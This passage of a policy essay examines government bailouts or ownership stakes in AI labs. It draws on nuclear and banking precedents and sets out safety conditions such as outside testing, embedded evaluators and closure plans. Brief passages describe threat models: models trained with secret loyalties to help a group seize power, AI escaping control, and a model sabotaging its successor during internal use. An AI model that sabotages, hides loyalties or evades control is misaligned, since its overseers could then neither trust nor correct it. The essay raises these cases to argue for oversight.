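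Investors can add to this pressure. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that labs would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and cloud companies that pay for training would not accept limits on their returns, so even a lab that started with safety as its goal would have to act like a profit-maximizer to keep its funding. If they are right, the pressure should be greatest when a lab is short of cash, because that is when it can least afford to lose a backer.

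Anthropic will be a test of this argument now that its shares trade publicly. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day on the Nasdaq and closer to $1 trillion by late November. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who say it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. The struggle began before the listing, so the stock market can't be its only cause.

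Labs may also want to slow down but feel unable to do so alone. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that within two weeks in June, both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still keep going, since it could lose customers and investors if it paused while its rivals continued, though a cynic would call the warnings publicity.

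### Could public money make a lab more careful?

If commercial pressure makes labs careless, a rescue might make them more careful by relieving that pressure. The essay on Schneier on Security argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders feared reckless corporate development, but that market incentives then came to drive their own companies. Under public ownership, officials could decide how much training to pay for by weighing its costs and benefits to the public, and aim for useful products instead of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

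Rose's results give this argument some support, because airlines with more money had fewer accidents. A rescue could also pay for a lot of safety work. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so a rescue of that size that reserved 5% for safety would provide $2.25 billion for it.

The effect of expected rescue on a lab's care would depend on which losses the government covered. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, fear of low profits reduces care and fear of accident costs increases it. Help that covered only commercial losses could therefore make a lab more careful, as long as its owners still expected to lose everything after a serious accident. If the government also paid the lab's accident costs, it would remove the reason for care. Trout notes that a disaster might lead to a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout, which would help preserve the fear of accidents.

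Money alone would probably not be enough to protect safety. Google has far more of it than a rescued lab would, and Google DeepMind still weakened its commitments. The banks that were approved for aid also became riskier, whether or not they received the money. Safety would benefit most if a government gave a lab enough money to relieve its immediate pressure and convincingly refused to rescue it again. A government would struggle to do both, because the first rescue would make the refusal harder to believe.

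A lab's care for safety also depends on why the government rescued it. If officials save a lab to keep the United States ahead of China, they will want it to stay ahead. The lab may no longer worry that a competitor will release a better chatbot next month, but its new backers will worry about the next Chinese model. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That description could fit a race between governments as well as one between companies, and stopping a race between governments might require a treaty.

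The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives this reply some support, since officials pressed the company to remove restrictions on how the military could use Claude. However, those restrictions did not concern how thoroughly Anthropic tested the model. A government might even accept a slower public release for security reasons while rushing the same model into military use.

The reply is weaker when a rescue has a different purpose. If officials stepped in to stop losses from spreading through the financial system, or to keep a service running for its customers, they would not need the lab to train the world's best model. They could pay to maintain its existing models and let it fall behind other labs.

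### The effect on the pace of AI development

People who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome a lab's failure, because it would take money and computers away from AI development. A rescue could keep development going at a pace that the market no longer supported. How much difference a rescue would make depends mainly on what other labs would do with the failed lab's resources without one.

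Suppose the lab uses 20% of the computing power used to train frontier models. If it fails during a boom, rivals might take on nine-tenths of that power, and the total would fall by only 2%. In a slump, they might take on only a quarter of it, and the total would fall by 15%. A rescue that kept the lab training at full speed would prevent either fall, so it would matter much more for the pace of AI in a general slump, which is also when a government would be most likely to consider one.

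If a lab failed, the remaining labs would have one fewer competitor and might spend longer on testing. But if Google or Microsoft bought the failed lab's computers cheaply and hired its best researchers, the buyer might advance faster than it or the failed lab would have alone. Chinese labs would continue regardless, and American officials might respond by encouraging the surviving labs to hurry.

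The effect on safety also depends on which lab fails. Anthropic had the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, though only a C+. If it closed and less careful companies took its customers, AI might advance a little more slowly but with less attention to safety. In a slump, rivals might not hire Anthropic's safety researchers.

A desperate lab could slow the industry in a much worse way by causing an accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years. Trout warns that investment across the AI industry could collapse after a comparable accident. So a rescue that prevented a reckless release might keep AI development going longer than letting the lab take that risk would.

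Expecting a rescue can also speed up AI development, even if the government never has to rescue a lab. If lenders expect a bailout and so charge 6.5% instead of 8% on data center loans, companies that borrow $100 billion save $1.5 billion a year. They can spend the savings on more chips, and some projects that would have lost money at 8% become worth building.

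## The state as both owner and regulator

A government that bought a failed lab would want the company to recover and sell more. As its regulator, the government would also have to stop the company from doing anything too dangerous, even if that reduced sales. Governments have had the same conflict between owning and regulating in nuclear power and public utilities.

### What ownership could improve

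An owner can find out more about a company than a regulator, who sees only what the company files, what inspectors notice and what employees report. The sole owner of a lab could ask for failed safety tests, plans for the next model or records of how the lab divides its computing power. A 5% shareholder learns little more than any other investor. A majority owner can elect directors, who can see nearly all internal records but must act in the company's interest and usually keep what they learn confidential.

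Congress could get much of this information by requiring labs to report it, without buying anything. But a reporting rule covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. If a model did something unexpected during training, an owner with staff at the lab could hear about it the same day.

A government owner could also pay for guards, staff vetting and protected computers, which a lab short of cash might put off. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers the more drastic step of merging all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. It expects a single project to be harder to steal from but more tempting to attack, and is unsure which effect would be larger. It adds that the US government could protect several private labs, or set strict security rules for them, without owning any.

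The clearest advantage of ownership is probably speed. An owner can stop a training run by telling the managers to, whereas a regulator needs a law that allows the order, and the lab can sue. If the run takes three months and a court suspends the order for four, the lab will finish the model before the order can take effect. But ownership helps only if the government wants to stop the run, and stopping one lab leaves its rivals free to continue.

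Full state ownership would also remove the outside shareholders who might press a lab to release models early. This would improve safety only if investors' demands for profit had made the lab less careful.

### Nuclear plants after their sale to competitive operators

American nuclear plants offer a partial test of whether the profit motive harms safety. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) explains that the industry's first four decades were run by regulated utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors. Regulators set these utilities' prices to cover their costs. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners.

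*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that changed hands with changes over the same years at those that did not. The reactors that changed hands became safer, with fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, fewer unplanned power changes of the sort that signal a malfunction, and less radiation exposure for workers. They also produced more electricity.

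Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The old utilities had less to lose from a shutdown, since their prices covered their costs. This explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. No US agency has comparable power over AI models, so an unsafe model might go on earning money. Hausman also warns that the result may not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has no future profits to protect. A lab close to bankruptcy would likewise have little future profit to protect.

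The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman thought. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods for one main measure, emergency shutdowns. The effect shrank, and it was not statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms. Neither side found that the sales made plants less safe, though nobody can directly measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

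Most of the old utilities were also private companies, so the study compares two kinds of private business and does not directly test state ownership. But it does count against the idea that a dangerous business becomes safer just because its owners care less about profit.

### Fines, sales and secrecy

Fines deter a company less when the government owns a large share of it. Suppose a regulator fines a lab $1 billion and the lab's value falls by the same amount. If the government owns 5% of the lab, private shareholders bear $950 million of the loss, and if it owns 51%, they bear $490 million. If it owns the whole lab, private investors lose nothing, and the money moves from one public account to another. A fine could still embarrass the managers or cost them their bonuses, but not if the government topped up the lab's budget afterwards and treated the matter as closed.

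A government that owns shares in a lab also loses money when it restrains the lab. Suppose that delaying a model for safety tests costs a profitable lab $10 billion. With no shares, the US government would lose $2.1 billion in revenue from the 21% corporate tax. It would lose about $2.5 billion with a 5% stake, about $6.1 billion with 51%, and all $10 billion with full ownership. The 5% stake adds little to the financial interest the government already has in any profitable company. Shares would matter relatively more for a lab that makes losses and pays no tax.

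State ownership could make an AI lab more or less secretive. A publicly traded company has to publish its accounts and warn investors about major risks, but it might stop doing so after a full government takeover. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, covers government-controlled corporations, so a state-owned lab might have to release records that a private one could withhold. But the act exempts classified information and trade secrets, and officials could place most of the important information about a frontier model in one of those categories.

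Regulators may also go easier on a public body because they see its staff as colleagues or depend on its services. The Department of War, for example, would find it awkward to testify against a lab whose models it used every day.

### Public facilities under environmental law

The best evidence on how governments regulate themselves comes from *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists Konisky and Teodoro. It compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same US laws. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and the Safe Drinking Water Act data cover 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. The comparisons adjust for differences such as facility size, state and county income.

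| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke clean air rules during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Committed a high-priority clean air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Received any penalty or warning for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
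| Received a fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Faced formal action for a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so 9% more means about one extra facility in a hundred. The largest gap, in testing and reporting, may be the most relevant to AI. Konisky and Teodoro consider it a better sign of how ownership affects behavior than the health violations, because a utility can have dirty source water through no fault of its own, but its managers decide whether to test the water and report the results.

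Public bodies may be harder to regulate than private companies for several reasons. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public one needs politicians to approve higher charges. A regulator can threaten to close a private company but could hardly close the US Navy, for example. Public bodies also have allies in government. After the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over a dam that broke environmental law, it got Congress to exempt the dam.

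The study covers mostly local government. Of the 346 public power plants, 302 belonged to local bodies and only 15 to the federal government. When Konisky and Teodoro looked at federal facilities separately, they found more violations than at private ones, but mixed results on penalties. When they included every large source of air pollution, instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in clean air violations was no longer statistically significant.

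A nationalized lab might resemble the Tennessee Valley Authority more than a town waterworks, since it would have powerful defenders in Washington and officials could say that national security depended on it. Selling public facilities is one remedy for violations, but Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions others, including stronger incentives and more help with compliance. The government could afford to provide that help to a lab it owned.

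### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Governments can have this conflict without owning anything. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants, and protecting the public from those plants. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes what happened when encouraging the plants conflicted with protecting the public.

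In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the commission decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commission refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to Congress only in confidence. In August it approved construction by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do", but feared that waiting might delay an important program.

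The commissioners were not simply reckless, since they required the utilities to settle the open questions before running the reactor. It suffered a partial meltdown in 1966 without seriously contaminating the area. But the advisers had the right information and the government kept it from the people living nearby, so the better access to information that comes with ownership would not by itself have helped those residents.

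The pressure to approve the permit came from American officials' fear of losing what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, had called a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, though Murray himself cast the only vote against it. The pressure did not come from shareholders, since private utilities were hesitant about nuclear power and the commission was trying to persuade them to adopt it. A government that saw AI as a race with China could feel the same pressure whether it owned all, part or none of a lab.

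Congress first tried to fix the problem with a 1957 law that made the advisers' reports public and required hearings on every reactor. The commission disliked these reforms but accepted them because it badly wanted another part of the law, which gave reactor owners up to $500 million of government accident insurance. Congressional staff had considered splitting the commission but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit enough experts. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, since so many people who understand frontier models work for the labs.

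By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to regulate and promote it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the law dividing these roles on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). In January 1975, the new NRC took over regulation, and another agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over research and promotion.

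The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) says that the Atomic Energy Commission had devoted far more money and staff to development than to regulation. The committee wanted the new regulator to have its own safety researchers so that it would not depend on the people promoting the technology. But the bill gave the regulator no power to license the government's own noncommercial nuclear research, and the Energy Department still oversees nuclear safety at most of its own sites. A law that created a strict regulator for private AI labs could easily leave a similar gap for a national lab.

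It is hard to say how much the split improved safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors that had longer reviews before they opened had fewer reportable safety events afterward. This suggests that close scrutiny helps, but the old commission was already tightening its rules before the split, partly because a court ordered it in 1971 to take environmental damage more seriously. Four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down, and a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

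The separation between owner and regulator can also weaken after it is set up. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners. If a president can dismiss regulators whenever they get in the way of a state-owned lab, putting the owner and the regulator in separate agencies doesn't achieve much.

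### TEPCO under state control

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan created a new nuclear regulator and rescued the plant's owner, TEPCO, which faced compensation claims it could not pay. In July 2012 a government-backed fund put ¥1 trillion (about $13 billion) into the company and received just over half of the voting rights, with the option to raise its share above two-thirds. The remaining shares continued to trade in Tokyo.

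TEPCO had been a poor operator under private ownership. In 2002 it admitted that it had falsified safety records for years, and had to shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The regulator at the time belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. When a whistleblower reported the falsification in 2000, the regulator took two years to make it public and revealed the whistleblower's identity to TEPCO.

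Problems continued after the state took control of TEPCO. In August 2013 about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a tank at Fukushima. In 2015 the company admitted that it had known for months that contaminated rainwater was running into the sea and had not told the public. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, an employee used a colleague's identity card to get into a control room in 2020, and inspectors later found that intruder detection equipment had been out of order for long periods. The exceptional difficulty of cleaning up after a meltdown partly excuses the leaks, but not the lax security at a different plant eight years after the takeover.

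The state also had a lot to gain from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. TEPCO expected each restarted reactor to improve its profits by roughly ¥100 billion a year, and the government planned to cover about ¥4 trillion of the cost of decontaminating land by selling its TEPCO shares at a profit. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012 outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, nevertheless barred TEPCO from operating the plant in April 2021 and did not lift the ban until December 2023. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in January 2026.

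State control therefore did not make TEPCO careful, but a separate regulator still acted against the government's financial interest. Japan took control of TEPCO and created the regulator within two months of each other, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two changes. The public had also just seen what a nuclear accident could do, which gave the regulator an advantage that an AI regulator may lack.

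### State control and the concentration of power

The conflicts so far involve a government that is too lenient with its own lab. Forethought worries instead that a government controlling the best AI could become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. It analyzed a merger of all Western AGI projects. Taking over one bankrupt lab would fall well short of that as long as other labs kept up, but Schneier and Sanders's plan to combine OpenAI's and Anthropic's training programs would be a partial step toward such a merger.

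Forethought describes three ways in which a merger would concentrate power. It would remove rival developers, who have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would leave the public with worse AI, because a monopoly has less reason to sell its best models widely and cheaply. It would also tie the one remaining developer more closely to the government than several developers would have been.

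In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power. It might train the models to have secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve the public but obeyed the group in a crisis. Outside experts would be more likely to notice this if there were several labs. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, but a government that could replace many of them with AI would need fewer people to agree. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next for the whole world.

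A government could build in protections, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought doubts these rules would last, because the government could repeal them once it had the power, whereas a private lab that stopped serving its customers would lose them to a rival.

Merging the labs could also have benefits. American labs would no longer race each other, and by pooling their computers they might get far enough ahead of China to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own labs and speeding up. Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" but is very uncertain. *AI centralization and the one ring*, which deliberately argues only one side, also warns about concentrated power but concedes that many separate developers may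 find it harder to agree on high safety standards. That difficulty matters most to people who worry more about AI escaping everyone's control than about a human dictator.

### Bostrom's alternative of widely held companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AI development in private companies but letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could ban a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies or tax them punitively. The model could have one leading company or several. Bostrom thinks the current system is fairly close to this model, and Anthropic's stock market listing brought it closer.

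Bostrom's proposal would separate the owner from the regulator, because the government setting the rules would gain from the companies' profits only through taxes and perhaps a small stake. He also expects foreign countries to feel less need to race if they can share in the profits. He trusts company law, which has centuries of practice behind it, more than an institution invented in a hurry.

Bostrom's argument about fairness is less convincing. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal share of a nationalized project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. For ordinary share ownership it is about 0.90 to 0.92. Open investment comes out slightly more equal only because nationalization would exclude the 96% of people who live outside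 the United States. Within the country, open investment would be far less equal, since the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. But shareholders do not always get a say, since founders can keep voting control, as Anthropic's have.

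Bostrom concedes several other weaknesses. Ordinary regulation may be too slow for AI, so officials might have to meet a company's managers constantly or work inside the company. That would restore some of the closeness between regulator and company that the model is meant to avoid. Rival powers would probably still run their own projects, because the United States could refuse to sell them the best models. If several companies competed, none could pause for long without falling behind. A single company would have more room to pause, but it would concentrate power.

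Some of the protections Bostrom proposes for investors could make the public less safe. To discourage the US government from seizing a company, he suggests keeping some data centers and model weights abroad, and perhaps letting a group of foreign governments, acting together, switch off American data centers. Each extra copy of the weights would give thieves another target. A promise never to nationalize would also rule out a takeover in an emergency, when the ability to stop a training run quickly might matter most.

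The model would also do little for a lab in distress, because it relies on investors to pay for AI, and a rescue is considered only once they have stopped. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation. The same people would have strong reason to resist costly safety rules and, if the shares collapsed, to demand a bailout.

### How the size of the stake changes the conflict

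The table compares the 5% that OpenAI has reportedly offered, assuming the shares carry no influence, with a 51% majority and with full ownership.

| Effect | Passive 5% stake | 51% majority | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside information | Little more than other investors get | Nearly everything, through directors | Everything |
| Security | No power to improve it | Can order improvements through the board | Can order and pay for them directly |
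| Stopping a training run | No power as a shareholder | Through the board, though other investors may sue | By direct order |
| Shareholder pressure for release | Unchanged | Remains, but the state can outvote it | None, though politicians may press instead |
| Regulator policing its own side | Slight conflict | Serious conflict | Most serious conflict |
| Private investors' share of a $1 billion fine | $950 million | $490 million | Nothing |
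| Government's loss if a delay costs $10 billion in profit | $2.5 billion | $6.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Secrecy | Little change | Public accounts continue if the shares still trade | Depends on information law and classification |
| Concentration of power | Little change | High | Highest |

A passive 5% stake does little to harm regulation or improve safety. Its main danger is political, since a president who had boasted about the public's shares might not want a regulator to push down their price.

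A majority stake would give the government most of the power of full ownership while keeping some outside checks. The remaining investors could sue over decisions that harmed them, and the company would still have to publish its accounts. But those investors would sue to protect their money, so they would be more likely to challenge a costly safety delay than a profitable rushed release. Full ownership would avoid such lawsuits, but it would also remove the shareholders who could object if officials misused the lab.

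The effect of state ownership depends on how many labs the government has a stake in, as well as the size of each stake. If the government owned all of one bankrupt lab, customers and researchers could still go to its rivals, and outsiders could compare its safety record with theirs. Sanders's bill would instead give the government half of every large AI company. The state could then influence all of them at once, and no large American lab would be fully independent of it.

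## Safety conditions a rescue could carry

A government can make a lab more careful without owning it, by writing safety rules into the rescue agreement and refusing to pay until the lab accepts them.

### Bargaining before the money arrives

The best time for a government to demand safety conditions is just before it pays. Suppose a lab's shareholders will get nothing if it goes bankrupt on Friday, while a rescue would leave them with shares worth $5 billion. Safety conditions that cost them $2 billion would still leave them $3 billion better off, so they should accept. If the government demanded the same conditions after the lab had the money, shareholders would lose $2 billion and gain nothing. The government would also find it harder to threaten to let the lab fail, because taxpayers would then lose their loan.

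Officials have this power only if they can refuse to rescue the lab. If they fear that its failure would cause a financial crisis, and the lab knows it, the lab can reject burdensome terms. A government with money set aside for an orderly bankruptcy could therefore bargain harder than one with no alternative to a rescue.

The Federal Reserve lost its bargaining power over AIG's trading partners by waiting too long to ask for concessions. It first lent to the insurer in September 2008 but did not ask eight large banks to accept less than AIG owed them until November. By then it was clear that the government would not let AIG fail. Only UBS offered a discount, of 2%, and only if the others did the same. The Fed gave up within days, and the banks got full value.

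Haste also affects the agreement's terms. Officials might have only a weekend to write technical rules for a company that knows far more about its models than they do. Levitin, Owens and Sitaraman (2020) write in *No More Bailouts* that legislators find it hard to vote against an emergency bill, so lobbyists load it with favors. Scherer, in a report for the Open Markets Institute, criticizes the 2008 rescues for giving companies extremely favorable terms with little chance for public comment.

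Having a proposal ready before a crisis can help it get adopted. Interviewed in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026), Ramzanali points out that Congress created a consumer protection bureau after the 2008 crisis partly because Warren, then a law professor, had already proposed one. Much of the discussion of bigger ideas, such as postal banking, came about five years after the crisis.

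Officials can also keep some power over a lab after signing by paying in stages, as they did with Chrysler. A lab that expected another $5 billion every quarter would have good reason to keep letting inspectors in.

### Limits on pay and dividends

After the September 11 attacks, Congress offered airlines guarantees on up to $10 billion of loans. An airline that accepted a guarantee had to impose a two-year pay freeze on anyone who had earned more than $300,000 in 2000. But the freeze did not apply to the $5 billion of grants in the same law, and only a handful of airlines received guarantees, so most of the industry took public money without any limit on pay.

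The 2008 bank rescue had broader limits. For three years, banks that took the government's money needed the Treasury's consent to raise their dividends. Congress tightened the rules on executive pay in February 2009, and by the end of that year most of the largest banks had repaid the money, partly to escape the rules. A lab could also repay early to escape safety conditions once investors returned, so the conditions should last for a fixed number of years regardless of repayment.

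Older contracts weakened the limits too. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to the unit whose trades had nearly destroyed it, because it had promised them before the rescue. A government can avoid this by making key staff waive such promises before it funds the rescue. Even then, companies will argue that they need exceptions. The Treasury appointed an official to set top pay at the seven companies that had received the most help. The rescue program's inspector general later found that this official's office had approved packages of $5 million or more for 49 people. The companies had argued that they would otherwise lose the staff they needed to repay taxpayers. A lab would have an even stronger case for exceptions, because its safety researchers could leave for a rival within days.

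A dividend limit would do little at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose investors hope to profit from a rising share price. But some of those investors also supply the labs with cloud computing, so a lab can pass rescue money to them by paying its bills. A useful limit would also cover contracts that pay shareholders above-market prices.

### British Energy

Britain attached different conditions to its rescue of British Energy, a private company whose eight nuclear plants produced about a fifth of the country's electricity. Wholesale power prices had fallen sharply, and in September 2002 the company asked the government for help. The government offered a £410 million loan within days and raised the limit to £650 million later that month.

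The permanent deal took until January 2005. Creditors exchanged their claims for new bonds and nearly all the shares, while the old shareholders kept 2.5% and some warrants. The government took on the cost of dealing with much of the company's used nuclear fuel. In return, British Energy had to pay 65% of its spare cash into a separate fund for dismantling its plants. The fund could convert its right to these payments into shares, and by 2009 it had raised more than £6 billion by selling them.

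Power prices recovered during the long negotiations, and the terms began to look harsh. In 2004 shareholders led by the hedge fund Polygon tried to block the deal, and the company took its shares off the stock exchange to stop them. The government was lucky that the company's board kept supporting the deal, because it had lent the first money before settling the final terms.

The European Commission, which polices state aid in the European Union, added its own conditions in September 2004. For six years, British Energy could not expand its fossil-fuel capacity in Europe beyond roughly its existing level or buy large hydroelectric plants in Britain. It also had to keep separate accounts for its nuclear business and could not normally sell to business customers below the wholesale price. The Commission wanted to stop the company from using public money to compete against rivals that had received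 none. The capacity limit was easy to check because a power station cannot be built in secret, but a subsidy between two divisions of the same company is much easier to hide.

None of these terms set standards for nuclear safety, because British reactors already needed a license from an inspectorate that could shut them down. American AI labs have no such regulator, so a rescue agreement would have to include safety rules as well as financial terms.

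### Possible terms for a lab

Some of those rules already exist as proposals for every lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a public affairs professor said the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed. A rescue agreement could apply some of the same rules to one lab with its consent, though Congress would probably still have to provide the money.

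| Condition | What the lab must do | Who checks | How the lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses for investors | Cancel old shares and turn unsecured debt into new ones | A bankruptcy court | Repay favored lenders just before the rescue |
| Outside testing | Submit each new model before using or selling it | Government testers or licensed firms | Submit an unfinished version and improve it later |
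| Evaluators inside the lab | Give outsiders the access that employees have | The evaluators, reporting to a regulator | Move sensitive work to a team they cannot see |
| Security for model weights | Meet a fixed standard against theft | Inspectors who stage break-ins | Leave copies with a less secure partner |
| Limits on training | Stay under a computing cap, or wait between models | Auditors with access to cloud records | Train on another company's computers |
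| Protected safety budget | Put money into a separate account | Independent trustees | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Closure plan | Show how it could shut down safely | A regulator that can reject the plan | Assume that a buyer will appear |

Making investors take losses reduces moral hazard, but at Anthropic it could also remove a safeguard. Canceling every old share would cancel the special shares that let the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors, so the rescue agreement would have to recreate them or replace them with something better. The lab should also stay liable for accidents. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that obeying AI safety laws should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

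The value of outside testing depends on what happens when a model fails or the testers run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one plan for mandatory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. A rescue agreement could instead require the lab to wait for approval. Amodei would let the government block both internal use and public release, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

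Testing only the finished model would still come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a model that sabotages its successor during internal use at the lab, months before release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

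Anthropic has begun to give such evaluators access. Begeek reports in *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) that six METR researchers have nearly the same access as employees and may publish what they find, except for sensitive information. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

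Both arrangements are voluntary. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the lab and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A rescue agreement could fix the last problem by letting only a regulator remove the evaluators and by withholding the next payment if the lab denied them access. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to labs, to keep companies from choosing the most lenient one.

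Securing model weights is one of the easier conditions to justify, since a thief could copy a distressed lab's best model while its managers were cutting costs. Security takes time as well as money. According to Stanton, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. A lab close to bankruptcy could hardly afford such a delay without public support.

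Limits on new training are harder to apply to one lab. Amodei suggests that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab produces such a model every four months, a 90-day wait leaves only about 30 days of use before the next arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

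If only the rescued lab had to wait, its rivals would keep going and the lab would lose customers and value, which is a strong reason to put the rule in a general law. A cap on computing power makes more sense for a single lab because it also cuts the cost of the rescue. Rivals would probably welcome the cap for the same reason that the European Commission limited British Energy's growth.

A protected safety budget could be held in a separate fund like British Energy's, whose trustees kept the money out of the company's control. The agreement should set the budget in dollars. If it instead reserved 5% of spending and the lab cut its spending from $40 billion to $20 billion, the safety budget would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion just when the lab was under the most pressure. The agreement should also specify the work to be funded, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, because a lab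 could describe almost any improvement to a chatbot as safety research.

### Planning for a lab's closure

A lab that nobody can shut down safely has a strong claim to another rescue. Large banks posed the same problem in 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act now makes them file "living wills", plans for going through bankruptcy without a bailout or a wider crisis. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can reject a plan and restrict a bank that doesn't fix it. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan fell short that December, so the regulators barred the bank from setting up new foreign banking units or buying certain businesses until it corrected the plan the following spring.

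A living will for a lab would have to answer questions such as these:

- Which customers, such as hospitals or government agencies, could not switch quickly, and how long would the lab keep its models running for them?
- Who would hold the model weights, who could buy them, and which copies would the lab delete?
- What would happen to half-trained models, and to AI agents in the middle of a task?
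- Which engineers would have to stay, and what would persuade them to?
- How would a buyer learn about each model's known flaws, and what would happen to customers' private data?

The plan would also need money. Suppose running the existing models costs $1 billion a month and customers pay $700 million a month when the closure begins. If those customers leave steadily over six months, revenue will average $350 million a month, and the lab will be short by $3.9 billion in total. The lab would have to put that money where its other creditors could not reach it.

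Creditors would also want to sell the weights to the highest bidder, who might be careless or foreign. A government that lent to the lab could take the weights as security for its loan. A sale would then generally need the government's consent or enough money to repay the loan, which would give officials time to check the buyer.

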